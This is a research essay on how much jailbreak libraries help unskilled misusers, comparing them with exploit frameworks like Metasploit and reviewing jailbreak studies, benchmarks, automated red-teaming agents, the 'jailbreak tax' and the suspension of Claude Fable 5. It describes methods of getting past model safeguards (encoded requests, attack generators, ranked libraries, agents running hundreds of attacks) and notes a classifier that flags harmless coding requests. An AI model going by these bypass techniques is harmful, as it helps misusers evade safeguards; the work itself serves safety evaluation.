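Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, took some of these differences into account. EPSS is a formula for estimating how likely attackers are to exploit a particular flaw, to help companies decide what to patch. Jacobs and colleagues built the first version from 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018, 921 of which had been exploited in the wild within 12 months. They recorded whether each flaw had exploit code in the public archive Exploit-DB, and whether it had a module in the Metasploit, Canvas or Elliot frameworks.

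The last column of the table shows how each feature changes the odds of exploitation when the other features in the formula stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

| Group of flaws | Number | Exploited within 12 months | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% | |
| Exploit code in a public archive | 2,212 | 16.5% | 4.5 |
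| Module in an exploit framework | 283 | 37.1% | 7.4 |
| Microsoft software | 1,333 | 21.2% | 11.5 |
| Apple software | 877 | 0.8% | 0.15 |

A flaw with a 2% chance of exploitation and no module has odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. A module multiplies those odds by 7.4, to about 0.15, or a 13% chance. That is a large difference, but being in Microsoft software makes a larger one. The formula includes the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of public references to it, but not the number of machines that run the program, so a module may partly be a sign that a program is popular. The formula also records only whether a module exists, so a module that developers wrote in response to attacks counts the same as one that came before them.

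Jacobs and colleagues suggest that users could apply the formula to estimate how much the probability would rise if somebody published exploit code. That estimate is valid only if flaws with and without code are alike in every way that the formula leaves out. This condition matters a great deal for estimating uplift, but hardly at all for a company choosing what to patch, because a module is a useful warning whether it causes attacks or merely accompanies them.

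A later version reduces the problem of timing. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, took 192,035 flaws as they stood on 1 December 2022 and looked for attacks over the next 30 days. Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of all the flaws, but 60.5% of those with a Metasploit module. The modules existed before the 30 days began, so attacks in that month could not have prompted them, although earlier attacks could have. A Metasploit module was a better predictor than inclusion on the US government's list of flaws with confirmed exploitation, of which 53.2% saw new attempts.

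Recorded attempts include those that failed and those against machines that did not have the flaw. The sensors also cannot distinguish criminals from researchers or companies testing their own defences. Jacobs and colleagues do not believe that legitimate tests make up a significant share of attempts, but they have no reliable way to estimate it. Since Metasploit is intended for testers, their tests could raise the figure for flaws with modules more than the figure for other flaws.

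Metasploit modules covered only 14.9% of the flaws that were exploited that month. For the other 85%, attackers must have used exploits from elsewhere. In 2022, programmers published exploits for 1,591 flaws on GitHub, while Metasploit added 94. An unskilled attacker without Metasploit therefore had much better alternatives in 2022 than in 2003, so the framework probably gave less uplift, unless the code on GitHub was too hard for that person to use.

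### Raw code and packaged code

In the first EPSS data, 16.5% of flaws with published exploit code had recorded exploitation within a year, more than four times the average for all flaws. The other 83.5% had none, so anyone who used published code to predict attacks would usually be wrong. *Expected Exploitability* (2021), a study of how to predict the appearance of working exploits, cites a compatible earlier conclusion by Allodi and Massacci that code in Exploit-DB is not a good indicator of exploitation in the wild.

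The difference between 16.5% for archived code and 37.1% for framework modules is more relevant to jailbreak libraries, which mostly package attacks that are already public. The difference is consistent with packaging helping attackers beyond publication alone. But framework developers also choose which flaws deserve a module, and they are likely to prefer reliable exploits for common software, many of which criminals would choose anyway. We can't tell from the two percentages how much of the difference comes from packaging and how much from this choice.

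Forecasters still treat public exploit code as a warning that a flaw may be attacked. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of systems for scoring software flaws, lists such code among the inputs to EPSS, which updates its estimates daily. A forecast can respond to a new exploit within a day, but it does not separate the effect of the code from the flaw's existing appeal to attackers.

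### Disclosure without exploit code

Part of what looks like the effect of an exploit may come from the announcement of the flaw. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) covers announcements and patches, using data from 14 honeypots. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random and counted the attacks on each during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Seven periods ended before Metasploit's first release in October 2003, so the study mostly describes attackers who did not have it.

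Arora and colleagues compared flaws that became public during the study with flaws that remained secret. Publishing a flaw without a patch raised attacks by an average of 0.74 a day on each machine (standard error 0.33). Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public lowered them by 0.48 a day. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was one, which fits Granick's point that patches help attackers write exploits.

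Arora and colleagues also tested whether the availability of exploit code affected attacks, and found no clear effect. Their estimate was slightly negative, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial increase or decrease. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and the measure of available code also included written explanations of how to exploit a flaw. The result neither supports nor undermines the later findings on exploit code.

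In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used a far larger dataset of 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms. They compared full disclosure, where the person who finds a flaw tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, where that person first tells the vendor or security companies. Full disclosure made the first attack more likely, made attacks spread faster and exposed more firms to them. The effect was stronger when people were reporting many flaws at the same time, which may mean that attackers take advantage of busy defenders.

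The total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure. Attacks began sooner after full disclosure, but they also ended sooner. In their summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham interpret this as a sign that defenders put countermeasures in place faster, so attackers moved on to other flaws. They therefore do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

This is hard to reconcile with Cyentia's results. Cyentia found much more activity where exploit code was public, and no faster repair when the code came before the patch. The two studies compared different things, since a full disclosure may describe a flaw without including a working exploit, and an exploit may follow a limited disclosure. They also measured defence differently, with Cyentia observing repairs directly and Mitra and Ransbotham inferring countermeasures from the end of attacks. A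 firm can block an attack with a signature or a settings change long before it installs a patch, so countermeasures could have improved without affecting repair times. Both studies support the view that attacks start earlier and reach more organisations when more information is public, but their results differ on whether the total number of attacks rises.

### Whether novices gained the most

Economic theory gives a reason to expect that they would. Arora and colleagues describe an attacker who compares the expected gain from a campaign with the cost of getting a working exploit. In their model, the attack is worthwhile if

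κ × [ρ × n × (1 − θ) − c] > C₀.

Here κ is the number of attacks the attacker can launch, ρ is the gain from each success, n is the share of machines that have the flaw, θ is the share of those machines whose owners have patched them, c is the cost of each attack, and C₀ is the cost of writing or acquiring the exploit.

Suppose an attacker can reach 10,000 machines, spends five cents on each attempt and gains $10 from each success. If 5% of the machines have the flaw and owners have patched half of those, the campaign is worth $2,000 before the cost of the exploit. An expert who can write the exploit with $1,000 worth of effort will attack, but a novice who would have to spend $5,000 on training or on hiring somebody will not. With a free module, the novice will attack too, and the expert, who would have attacked anyway, saves $1,000. If owners have patched 90% of the vulnerable machines,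 the attempts cost as much as they bring in, so neither will attack even with a free exploit.

The same calculation explains why many attackers ignore new exploits. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that an attacker with working exploits has little reason to add another while enough machines remain vulnerable to the old ones. They tested this on attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded against more than a million computers, comparing pairs of attacks on the same software on the same computer. More than two years passed before the second attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one, and three or four years passed before attackers had completely replaced their exploits.

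This appears to conflict with the decoy study, in which attackers tried new modules within a day or two. But a small, fast group could have produced the bursts while most criminals kept using what they already had. If so, a framework that keeps adding new exploits would be much less useful to most criminals than the size of its collection suggests.

Novices could also rent exploit kits instead of using Metasploit, which the comparison with 2003 leaves out. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier research on an underground market where exploit writers rent their work to other criminals. These kits contained at most ten to twelve exploits, but a few that work against common software may be enough. Metasploit saves an unskilled criminal with money and the right contacts the cost of renting a kit, but it helps someone who has neither much more.

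None of these studies identifies the attackers, so none can show which of those two kinds of novice was more common, or whether novices launched most of the additional attacks. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier came closest, and they inferred the opposite from data that would have missed most amateurs. Good evidence shows that exploitation comes sooner and reaches more organisations when exploit code is public, and the code is probably part of the reason. Metasploit's design makes it plausible that it mainly helped beginners, but the attack records do not establish this, and the jump from 1% to 30% in the worked example remains an assumption.

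## Experiments on how much skill a jailbreak takes

Researchers can recruit volunteers, give them a language model and watch them try to jailbreak it, whereas they can't question the unknown people behind recorded attacks on software. They can also time experts at the same task, or run thousands of published jailbreaks automatically. These experiments are evidence about two numbers from the worked example: p₀, the chance of getting past a model's safeguards without a library, and p₁, the chance with one. If p₀ is already close to 100%, a library can add almost nothing at this step.

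### Volunteers against GPT-3.5

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before, through social media and word of mouth. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 and were classed as novices. The other half, the "experts", rated theirs at 6 or more. Everyone was asked to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they liked, and each received a $15 gift card.

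The researchers scored the replies by hand for how much forbidden detail they contained. Experts reached the higher scores more often and tended to succeed more times, while some novices failed at every attempt. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the experts began by simply asking for the story, and GPT-3.5 refused them all. Almost half the novices then made small changes to the request, which also failed. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people often succeeded whatever their expertise. Novices invented a type of jailbreak that the researchers had not found in the 448 existing prompts they collected, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed story.

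GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the study is weak evidence of how often a beginner would succeed today. It is more useful as evidence about why the experts did better. Forty-one of them imitated jailbreaks they already knew, often reusing the same key words, so they had in effect memorised part of a library. Giving novices a real library might therefore have closed much of the gap, but Yu and colleagues did not test this, because they deliberately showed nobody any examples. Part of the gap may also have come from persistence. A flat payment gave participants little reason to continue after a few refusals, and people who consider themselves good at jailbreaking may enjoy it more.

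Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. They did not do significantly better than the others (p = 0.116), which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that people could manage without such help. But a comparison of 46 people with ChatGPT and 46 without could easily miss a moderate benefit, and asking a 2023 chatbot for ideas is very different from running a modern attack generator.

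Yu and colleagues also tested the prompts they had collected, using 161 forbidden questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Only four of the 448 prompts worked more than half the time on average across all the questions and models. Using one of those four took hardly any skill, but an attacker first had to know which ones they were. A ranked library would have provided that information.

### How long experts need

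Since then, jailbreaking has become much harder for some models and some kinds of request. The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests to a given model, and measures how long they take to find in separate categories such as biological misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

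The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the time needed to find one varies a great deal. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In May 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported a result for an OpenAI model.

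| Model | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a public attack | UK AI Security Institute |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new attack | UK AI Security Institute |
| One model, tested on two types of request | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
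| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber attacks | 6 hours | The Decoder |

Most of the improvement comes from companies' deliberate work, such as adding separate models that monitor conversations. More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A company can therefore release a very capable model that a well-known prompt will jailbreak, and the institute reports that this was true of some recent systems. It also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

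These times don't measure p₀. They come from a small number of models and from people who do this for a living, and the same team presumably gets faster with practice. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice who receives a finished jailbreak may need only minutes to use it.

How much a library helps depends on the model and on how new the library's attacks are. If public attacks still work on a model, a library saves the user a search and some trial and error. A library of public attacks adds nothing against a model that resists them all, until someone contributes a new one. Until the provider blocks that new attack, the library could replace most of a day's expert work with a few minutes of a beginner's time, as in the third row of the worked example.

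How long that period lasts depends on how well the provider fixes the weakness. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but the institute could not verify the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 testing, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round before that model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

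Anthropic has reported a much stronger result for Claude Fable 5. More than 1,000 hours of bounty testing, in which outsiders earn rewards for breaking a company's safeguards, produced no universal jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator, a prolific pseudonymous jailbreaker, disputes this. Whether a particular jailbreak refutes Anthropic's claim depends on how widely it works. Getting one shocking reply out of a model is much easier than finding what Davies describes as a recipe for consistently extracting harmful and accurate information. But 1,000 hours without success do not prove that no such recipe exists. Many bounty hunters who each try for an afternoon may repeat one another's failures, and the total hours don't measure their skill.

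### Published jailbreaks in bulk

A misuser with a library would not pick a prompt at random, and would probably keep trying until one worked. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) found that a program choosing among 70 published jailbreaks reached average success rates as high as 97% across 15 open-weight models. Closed models were too expensive for the main experiment, so the paper covers them only in a small case study of xAI's Grok.

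The "average Jane" of the title is a malicious user without expertise, but no such person took part. The experiment shows that software can do the choosing, but not whether a beginner would find, install and run that software. The choice of models also limits the 97% as evidence of uplift, because people who run an open-weight model privately can remove its refusals instead, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as cheap.

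The MLCommons benchmark, released in October 2026 by an industry and academic consortium, tested published jailbreaks with a more direct comparison. Maple and colleagues selected 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, and sent them to eight open-weight models, first in plain words and then in versions altered by known jailbreaks. Each attempt was a single message, with no follow-up after a refusal. An automatic judge marked a reply unsafe if it either treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave practical help with it. The results cover 11 jailbreaks because the judge could not reliably score a twelfth.

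| Type of harm | Unsafe replies to plain requests | Unsafe replies with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All 11 types | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Jailbreaks made the most difference where models were best at refusing plain requests. This is expected, because a jailbreak can only add unsafe replies where the model would otherwise refuse. The increase was 7.57 percentage points overall, but much larger for some of the most serious harms.

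Results varied even more by model than by type of harm. Unsafe replies rose by about 21 points on average for the three small models but fell for three of the five large ones (Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6). Maple and colleagues can't yet explain why. A model may refuse because it recognises the form of a jailbreak, it may fail to understand the altered request, or the judge may fail to understand the reply. The average for the small models may also be slightly too high, because one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was used to help generate one of the attacks and choose how the attacks were set up.

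The average increase understates how much a library helps someone who can choose among jailbreaks, since the most successful category produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time and the least successful 12.0%. But it overstates uplift because the benchmark compares a jailbreak with a plain request, whereas most misusers would try something else after a refusal, as the volunteers in the 2024 study did. Some would find a working prompt with a search engine.

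The judge is another source of doubt. Maple and colleagues checked it against 859 replies that people had labelled. It passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would report at least that share as unsafe even if every reply were safe, and the reported total under attack was 18.65%. The benchmark probably contained many more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, than the labelled set did. That could explain the low totals, but the judge's true error rate in the main results is unknown. The comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages if the judge makes similar mistakes with each model, but Maple and colleagues warn that it may not.

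The benchmark also leaves out closed models. Using open-weight models let MLCommons control who kept copies of its private prompts and avoid companies whose terms of service may forbid such testing. As a result, neither of the two large experiments provides much evidence about the hosted models with the strongest safeguards, where a new jailbreak could be most useful to a misuser.

### Automated testers and unreliable scores

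Even with a good library, somebody has to choose the attacks, write the scripts and read the results. AI agents can now do much of this. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that takes instructions in ordinary language. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, covering 68 harmful goals. According to the agent's own scoring, 85% of the attacks succeeded.

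Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote Dreadnode's paper and co-created PyRIT, says the agent saves testers from configuring attacks by hand. He accepts that it also lowers the skill that attackers need, but argues that the techniques were already public and that access and scale are what have changed. Nobody has measured how far the required skill has fallen. The published run had a single operator, and Dreadnode has not formally compared the agent with human experts. Dheekonda says skilled people still do better at some tasks, including long chains of reasoning and attacks with few precedents.

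The three hours covered only part of what the agent can do, and a full assessment takes days. Llama Scout dates from April 2025, and its results don't show how a current leading model would respond. The same model, Kimi 2.5, wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked, so a mistaken idea of success could have affected both the attacks and the judgments. Dreadnode chose it because better-protected models sometimes refused to plan the attacks. A novice using such an agent would therefore also need a model that wouldn't refuse, though one is fairly easy to find among open-weight models.

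Speed is also less useful against a hosted model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that some companies look for malicious users and ban them. Several hundred forbidden requests in an afternoon would be an obvious sign of misuse. A professional tester with permission doesn't have this problem, but a malicious user would have to keep creating accounts or rely on a few well-chosen attempts.

High success rates from automated tools are also somewhat suspect. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran four free tools, garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, against four models. They then checked the tools' verdicts against their own hand labels for more than 1,000 replies. In the worst case, garak got 37% of its verdicts on successful attacks wrong. Reported success rates also varied widely between tools. For jailbreak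 attempts on GPT-4o, garak reported 55% and PyRIT 9%. Some of that difference comes from the prompts and some from the scoring.

Several errors had trivial causes. One tool treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had used it in a sentence agreeing to help. Another missed a successful attack because it required a colon that was not there. Tools that used a language model as the judge were more reliable, but they also made mistakes, such as counting a reply as a refusal when it contained both a refusal and the forbidden answer. These results are for versions from late 2024, and the developers may have fixed many of the faults since then.

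Such errors matter less to some misusers than to testers. A person who wants a fake news story can see at once whether the model wrote one. A novice who asks a technical question can see that the model answered, but may not know whether the answer is right.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments compares what beginners achieve with and without a library. Yu and colleagues studied beginners but gave them no library, and no beginners took part when Shukla and colleagues and MLCommons tested collections of jailbreaks. A randomised trial could make the comparison by giving the library to beginners chosen by chance, so that the two groups would differ, on average, only in whether they had it.

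The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI. A trial of jailbreak libraries could use the same structure, giving both groups the same protected model but only one group the library.

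Researchers would first recruit people who have never jailbroken a model, and check this with a short practical test because self-ratings are unreliable. One group would get the model and a search engine. The other would also get a current library and its ordinary instructions. Because the first group could find the library by searching, researchers would have to block its pages and any copies while leaving forums and social media open. The first group would then represent a world where individual prompts circulated but nobody had assembled them into a library.

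The experiments could use harmless requests. With a provider's cooperation, researchers could make a test model refuse a harmless topic as firmly as it refuses questions about weapons, then ask participants to get a full answer about it. The researchers would need to apply all the provider's safeguards to that topic, including any monitoring and bans, or the test would be too easy. Participants should earn more if they succeed, because real attackers have a reason to persist.

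The main result would be the share of each group that obtained a complete and correct answer within a fixed time, perhaps one working day. The answers should be graded by people who don't know which group each came from, because automatic tools can grade them badly. The difference between the two shares would be p₁ − p₀. If the true shares were 50% and 70%, as in the example of a library used against weak safeguards, a trial would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If strong safeguards reduced the shares to 1% and 5%, it would need about 280 people per group.

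Two additions would make the trial much more informative. A third group could use an agent that chooses and runs the attacks, which would show whether automation helps people who cannot understand a library on their own. Researchers could also recruit experienced jailbreakers and divide them in the same way. If the library helped novices much more than experienced jailbreakers, that would support the idea that it replaces skill.

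Such a trial would not be expensive by the standards of AI companies, but its results would go out of date quickly. A provider might block everything in the library a week later, or a contributor might add a jailbreak that works on every request. Researchers would have to repeat the trial as models and libraries changed, ideally with both a well-protected model and a poorly protected one. They would also need separate experiments to estimate r, because a participant who gets a complete answer has only passed the first step.

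## What a successful jailbreak is worth to a misuser

Getting past a model's refusal doesn't help a misuser if the answer is unusable or was just as easy to get elsewhere. Several experiments measure how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers. Evidence on whether misusers could get the same answers as easily elsewhere comes from comparisons between models and from a dispute in June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for more than two weeks.

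### Replies that comply but don't help

Many papers on jailbreaks claim success rates close to 100%. Souly and colleagues suspected that the scoring was too generous. One paper had reported that translating questions into a minority language got past GPT-4 43% of the time, and had quoted the start of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test and read the full replies, they found no usable information about explosives.

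Their scoring program, StrongREJECT, uses a language model as a judge. The judge decides whether the reply was a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it was:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague reply rated 0.25 on both scores 0.25, but a program that only looked for refusals would count it as a complete success. To check the scores, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies. On average, a program that searched for typical refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 higher than the raters did, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher.

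They then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. But someone who tried every jailbreak on each question, and could identify the best reply, would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models. The questions had easy answers, though, so the high score is not evidence that jailbreaks preserve a model's more advanced abilities.

A low average could mean that the model refused or that it answered badly. To separate these possibilities, Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral that its developers had retrained not to refuse. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from adding one. They also tested the jailbreaks on GPT-4o with 171 harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals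 tended to produce worse answers.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss more exactly. They needed questions with known answers, and it is hard to say whether, for example, one set of bomb instructions is better than another. So they made models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Llama models to turn down mathematics or biology, and they reworded school maths problems to mention bombs or drugs so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers, leaving out any reply in which the model still refused. The tax is the share of accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

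jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. The most damaging jailbreak reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26%, even though some jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

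The jailbreaks that damaged the model's answers most came from attack generators that repeatedly rewrite the request. Souly and colleagues had found the same type of generator among the most effective. The results probably differ because of the kinds of questions used, since a general explanation can survive some rewording, but a small change to a maths problem can change its answer. The generators damaged the answers even though Nikolić and colleagues had instructed them not to change the question.

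Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic got a different result with Claude models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length, and when jailbroken it still did better on every set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

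Stronger models therefore lose less of their ability when jailbroken, at least with some jailbreaks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and stronger models were better at decoding it. None of the 28 needed a language model to write the prompt, so the test left out the generators that use one to rewrite requests, which had reduced performance the most in the earlier study. It is unclear whether stronger models also lose less ability with those.

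Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, which is more like an expert's approach than a beginner's. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, the separate models that screen requests and replies. But the strongest one evaded them 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues associate it with well-resourced attackers, but advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Anthropic has little to gain from that conclusion, which removes one reason to think its models are safe.

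Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 acting as an agent, a smaller group of jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. One possible reason is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and one error ruins the result, it finishes the task about 35% of the time. If a jailbreak reduced the success rate on each step by 7.7%, to about 83%, the model would finish only about 16% of the time.

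### What else a misuser could use

A misuser who wants help with a cyber attack can often get it from a more permissive model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test that the data company Scale AI ran in September. Scale sent 1,849 human-written requests to six models, and a language model judged whether each reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, which was open-weight, gave such replies to 44% of the requests. Every leading closed model gave them to less than 16%, and the best two to less than 1%.

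Scale sells this kind of testing. Its comparison measures models' willingness to comply more than their ability, because the judge did not run the code to see whether it worked. Each request was a single message, so the test doesn't show how many more answers a persistent user could have got. The requests also used 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate, so the 44% is not a rate for plain questions. Oathout and colleagues still reasonably conclude that when a closed model refuses, an attacker can turn to another model.

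An attacker can also use an open-weight model that no longer refuses. Dolphin, one such model, was already available in 2023, and Souly and colleagues found that it often gave good answers to forbidden questions. Retraining a model to stop refusing seems to do little harm to its abilities. When Nikolić and colleagues retrained their Llama models to answer questions the models had been refusing, accuracy stayed close to normal. An attacker with a retrained model therefore avoids most of the jailbreak tax.

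The main disadvantage of open-weight models is that they lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its combined index of model ability, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber security higher, at six to seven months. In October 2026 it ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model in that field.

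For someone who could use either kind of model, the value of jailbreaking the hosted one is roughly

gain = H × (1 − t) − A,

where H is the hosted model's chance of completing the task without safeguards, t is the jailbreak tax, and A is the chance with the best unrestricted alternative. The formula assumes that the jailbreak works. The taxes in the table are close to the averages for Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and the other figures are invented.

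| Invented case | H | t | A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task that most models do well | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.93 | −0.06 |
| Task that the hosted model does better | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| The same task with a costlier jailbreak | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Task that only the newest hosted models can do | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Where the gain is negative, the misuser would do better with the altered open-weight model. Nobody needs to jailbreak a leading model to write an ordinary phishing email. The gain is largest for an ability that has just appeared in hosted models, because the alternatives are poor until open models catch up. If the current lag continues, catching up would take about half a year for cyber attacks. A jailbreak that works in the first weeks after a major release is therefore worth much more than one added to a library a year later, even if both work equally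 well.

These new abilities may also be the most dangerous. Even if open models lag only slightly on average, the difference in risk can be large if the newest closed model can carry out an attack that no open model can. Some people would also find a jailbroken chatbot more convenient, since the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and a beginner may not know how to run one.

Someone who wants working attack code may not care which model wrote it, so another model may serve as well as the jailbroken one. Users of exploit frameworks have no close equivalent, because a criminal who wants one company's customer records can't get them by breaking into a different company.

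### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

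Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* (2026). Amazon called government officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

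Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality reliably, so it suspended both models for everyone.

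Anthropic defended itself by arguing that the jailbreak gave little uplift. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In a fuller comparison that Anthropic published later, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, all weaker than Fable 5, also found the flaws. All eight models tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

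If the comparison is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra help in finding those flaws. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in getting its models back on sale. Its post does not include the instructions each model received or how many attempts each needed. And if every model can find these flaws, testing on them doesn't show whether the jailbroken Fable 5 would also have found harder ones that the others would miss. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5 and only unlocked a type of low-risk request that the company blocks as a precaution.

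Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, supported Anthropic's account. She told Axios that the Amazon researchers had found the flaws by asking the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. She had read the report because Anthropic shared it with her.

Officials saw a greater danger in Fable 5 than in the weaker models that could find the same flaws. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated, when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows what this jailbreak had produced, but it is less reassuring about what a better jailbreak of Fable 5 might produce. No tester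 had found a universal jailbreak, however.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic has not said how many more false alarms the classifier causes, so outsiders can't compare the inconvenience to programmers with the benefit.

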